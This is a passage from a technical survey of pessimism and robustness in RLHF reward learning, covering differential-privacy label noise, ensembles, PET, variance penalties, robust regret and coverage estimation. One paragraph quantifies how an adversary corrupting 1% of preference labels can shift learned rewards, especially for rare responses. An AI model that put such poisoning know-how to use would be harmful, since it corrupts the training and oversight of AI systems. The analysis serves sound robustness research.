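Random errors in the labels do much less damage if the learner knows how often they occur. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who don't want to reveal their true preferences. Each labeller reports the true label with probability $1-p$ and the opposite label with probability $p=1/(e^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}}+1)$. The privacy parameter $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ limits how much anyone can learn from one report, and smaller values give more privacy.

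If the labels are coded as $z=\pm1$ and the true reward gap is $\Delta$, the learner sees $z$ with probability

$$(1-p)\,\sigma(z\Delta)+p\,\sigma(-z\Delta).$$

The algorithm maximizes this likelihood and then subtracts a coverage-based penalty, as KL-PCB does. Wu and colleagues bound the regularized loss by a quantity of order

$$\frac{D_\star^2\,e^R\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\beta\,(1-2p)^2\,n},$$

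where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class, $R$ is the reward range and $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. Compared with public labels, the sample size is in effect multiplied by $(1-2p)^2$. They also give a lower bound that matches in $n$ and the privacy parameter.

| $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}$ | Share of labels flipped | Private labels equivalent to one public label |
|---|---|---|
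| 0.5 | 38% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.08 |

The last column is exact only when the two responses are equally good. When one response is clearly preferred, most of the information about the size of the reward gap $\Delta$ comes from the rare labels that favor the other response, and random flips make those labels hard to distinguish. At $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}=1$, one public label carries as much information as about 21 private ones for a gap of 3, and about 140 for a gap of 5. For a fixed flip rate, the information in a label falls like $e^{-2\Delta}$ instead of $e^{-\Delta}$, so the factor $e^R$ in the printed bound should apparently be $e^{2R}$.

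A learner who ignores the flips will underestimate the reward gaps. With $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dp}}=1$, a true gap of 1 looks like a gap of 0.43.

Deliberate corruption is harder to correct. In 2024, Mandal and colleagues studied an adversary who alters a fixed fraction of the comparisons. Suppose the adversary can alter 1% of 10,000 comparisons, and both responses in each comparison are drawn from a reference policy that produces a common, an occasional and a rare response with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. About 1,784 comparisons pair the occasional response with a different one. By changing 100 of those labels, the adversary can shift the occasional response's win rate by 5.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.22 when the win rate is near 50%. Only about 20 comparisons pair the rare response with a different one, so the adversary can choose all of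 their labels.

If an adversary can corrupt 1% of the labels, the number of corrupted labels grows with the dataset, so the error they add is constant in $n$. This error grows as the comparator's coverage gets worse. If the learner knows the corrupted fraction, it can keep every reward function that would fit the data after changing that fraction of the labels. Pessimism over this wider set avoids responses whose apparent quality could come from corrupted labels, but it also avoids good responses that are just as rare in the data.

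### Ensembles of reward models

The worst case over a confidence set is usually intractable to compute for neural networks, so a common replacement is to train $K$ reward models from different random starting points and score each response by the lowest of their estimates. This still takes a worst case, but it no longer guarantees that at least one estimate is equal to or below the true reward.

If the errors of the five models in an ensemble are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five overestimate a given response's reward with probability $2^{-5}$, or about 3%. Among 1,000 candidate responses, about 31 will have a minimum above their true reward, and optimization favors these responses. Models trained on the same labels also tend to share errors, which makes the problem worse. Comparisons don't determine each model's offset at any prompt, so one has to subtract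 each model's average over the reference policy's responses before taking the minimum. Otherwise, the minimum may select the model with the lowest offset.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports an early test of ensembles. The method uses only recorded trajectories but collects labels in batches, each time choosing the pairs of segments on which its reward models disagree most. Shin, Dragan and Brown compared ensembles against dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. A simulated labeller always preferred the segment with the higher true reward, and a standard offline algorithm then trained a policy on the learned reward.

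Shin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. On the five tasks where rewards mattered most, choosing by ensemble disagreement gave an average score of 97.5, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is training with the true reward. Choosing at random gave 87.1, and choosing by dropout disagreement gave 71.9. The averages come from three runs. Shin and colleagues state that ensembles beat random choice on all five tasks, but their table shows random choice ahead on a traffic task, by 110.1 to 89.0. They used the ensembles only to choose pairs, not to lower the reward, so the experiment tests the ensembles' uncertainty estimates but not pessimism.

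Their check of the benchmarks has held up better. They replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero or a constant, and performance dropped substantially on only five. On one running task with expert data, the policy trained with the true reward scored 467.8, and the one trained with a constant reward scored 511.1. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence of the learned reward's quality.

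### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from the maximum likelihood reward and fine-tunes it to minimize

$$J_r(\pi_r^N)-J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathcal L(r),$$

where $\pi_r^N$ is best-of-$N$ sampling with the reward $r$, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels. At each step, the system finds the best of $N$ responses under the current reward model. It then lowers their rewards relative to the reference policy's responses, as far as the labels allow. Developers can afterwards optimize a policy against the result without a KL penalty.

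The theorem for PET bounds the loss relative to any best-of-$N$ policy that the data cover, if the reward class contains the true reward. It does not apply to policies trained with PPO. It also seems to be missing a condition, because PET fixes one reward function before choosing a policy, as does the version of DPO with an SFT loss.

In the second prompt of the construction that Huang and colleagues used against the KL penalty, the reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and the data may contain neither. The two rewards that disagree about $a_1$ and $a_2$ then have the same PET objective, so the method may return the wrong one. If it does and $N=n$, best-of-$N$ gives the bad response about 39% of the time and loses about 0.2 compared with always giving $a_0$, at every sample size. For $a_0$ to be an allowed comparator, the reward class must also contain a function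 that ranks it first, but that function can fit the labels badly. A convex reward class or a small $N$ would rule out this failure.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on the TL;DR summarization data with one-billion-parameter models and $N=64$. A larger language model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The table gives the results after PPO training.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
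|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward clearly prevents the collapse in the second row. But its best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a KL penalty, and the table has no error bars. In direct comparisons with six baselines, PET's summaries won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. With best-of-$N$ sampling, the benefit shrank from 9.8 points at $N=16$ (38.2% against 28.4%) to 2.6 points at $N=128$ (36.8% against 34.2%).

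The PET experiments also included a task of writing positive film reviews, where the model that generated the preference labels provides the true score. PET scored 98.3, and DPO, the best baseline, scored 95.0. The comparison left out InferenceTimePessimism because the experiments were limited to 64 samples per prompt, while the original experiments with that method used 8,192.

A KL divergence of 114 is hard to reconcile with guarantees based on density ratios. By Jensen's inequality, $C^\pi\ge e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, so the policy's averaged density ratio is at least $10^{49}$. If the reference policy's responses represent the data, the policy succeeded because the network generalizes well to new responses, and density-ratio coverage doesn't explain its success.

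### A penalty equal to the variance

Another replacement for the confidence set subtracts a multiple of the variance of the reward estimate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of this penalty. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution $p$, for instance the spread of an ensemble. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them:

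$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leave the variance alone. This costs $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is also the KL coefficient for the policy, the penalty is the variance divided by $2\beta$. Three common ways to combine an ensemble are special cases. A very large $\beta$ gives the average, a very small $\beta$ gives the minimum, and the Gaussian formula gives the average minus a multiple of the variance.

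The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate for other distributions. For example, eight of ten models might give a response a reward of 1 while the other two give it 0.

| $\beta$ | Exact value | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At the smaller values of $\beta$, the formula gives a lower value than any of the ten models. With five models, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula for small ensembles because the exact expression is also hard to estimate from so few samples.

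The derivation doesn't show that this is the right amount of pessimism. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they set the adversary's coefficient and the policy's coefficient equal for simplicity, although the two have different roles. They also derive a version from Bayesian inference in which uncertainty raises the reward by the same amount.

The variance penalty does keep the main step of the pessimism proof if the uncertainty is well calibrated. Suppose that the true reward of every response is within $k\sigma$ of $\mu$. The inequality

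$$k\sigma\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{k^2\beta}{2}$$

means that $\tilde r$ exceeds the true reward by at most $k^2\beta/2$. The policy that maximizes $\tilde r$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E_\pi\left[k\sigma+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\right]+\frac{k^2\beta}{2}$$

for every comparator $\pi$, so only the comparator's uncertainty matters. If training also includes a KL penalty, the bound gains $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For $k=3$ and $\beta=0.05$, the constant $k^2\beta/2$ is 0.225. Calibration is the difficult part, since nothing in a network's training ensures that ensemble members disagree wherever they are wrong.

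### Robust regret instead of robust value

A policy optimized for the worst-case reward function may lose too much value under likely ones. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case value is therefore the wrong objective. They instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the best policy's value and the learned policy's value under the same reward function.

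In the version that their algorithm uses, the plausible rewards at each prompt are those whose absolute differences from $\hat r$ sum to at most $\omega$. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$, the two worst cases have simple forms:

$$\text{lowest value}=\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\omega\max_i\pi_i,\qquad\text{highest regret}=\omega+\max_i(\hat r_i-\omega\pi_i)-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle.$$

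Take three responses with estimated rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and let $\omega=0.3$.

| Policy | Probabilities | Estimated value | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Robust regret | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Robust value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Maximizing the lowest value splits the probability evenly between the top two responses, even though one has a higher estimated reward. The robust-regret policy also gives probability to both, but it gives more to the response with the higher estimate. In training, the correction is a bonus for responses that have a high estimated reward and a low probability under the current policy.

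Wang and colleagues measured quality with a separate, stronger reward model that training didn't use. The highest score during training was 1.43 for their method, 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for GRPO (a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt), and only 0.79 for maximizing the worst-case value. Developers without access to the stronger model couldn't know when to stop training to get these scores.

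The low score for the worst-case value doesn't directly apply to pessimism based on coverage, because the set of plausible rewards in this comparison allows the same error for every response, however often the response appears in the data. A confidence set built from data would allow little error for common responses.

Minimizing regret also gives up pessimism's guarantee of doing at least as well as any response whose reward is known exactly from the data. Suppose the data show that one response has reward 0.5 and contain nothing about another, whose reward could be anything from 0 to 1. Pessimism chooses the known response. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses each response half the time, because the unknown one could be better or worse by 0.5. If the unknown response has reward 0, this policy earns 0.25 on average, which is 0.25 less than the known response.

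### Estimating coverage for a real dataset

Nobody appears to have published a coverage coefficient for a neural reward class on a real preference dataset. The available evidence concerns density ratios, and it is discouraging. Ye and colleagues cite training runs in which the average ratio between the trained policy and its starting point exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two instruction-tuned models from the same family, one of which would generate the data for training the other. They conclude that coverage coefficients probably become extremely large in realistic settings.

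That conclusion holds for density ratios but may not hold for coefficients that depend on the reward class, such as $C_r^\pi$ or $C_{\mathrm{game}}$, which can be small even if the density ratio is infinite. Computing them for a neural network requires finding, among the functions that fit the data, the one that is most wrong about the comparator. This is the same intractable problem as finding the worst case in a confidence set. The definition of $C_r^\pi$ also contains the true reward, which is unknown.

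Density ratios are easier to compute when developers know the probabilities that both the policy and the reference model assign to each response. Many datasets mix responses from several models, including commercial ones whose owners don't release these probabilities. Sampling can also miss rare responses that contribute heavily to $C^\pi$. If a policy gives a response 0.1% of the time and its reference probability is $10^{-8}$, that response alone contributes 100 to $C^\pi$. A sample of 500 responses from the policy has a 61% chance of missing it, and the estimate would then be about 1 if the other density ratios are near 1.

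Two cases are simpler. With fixed features, anyone can compute $C_{\mathrm{lin}}^\pi$ from the recorded pairs and a sample of the policy's responses, but the result is meaningful only if the reward is linear in those features. For best-of-$N$ sampling from the policy that generated the data, the density ratio is at most $N$, so bounding it requires no estimation.
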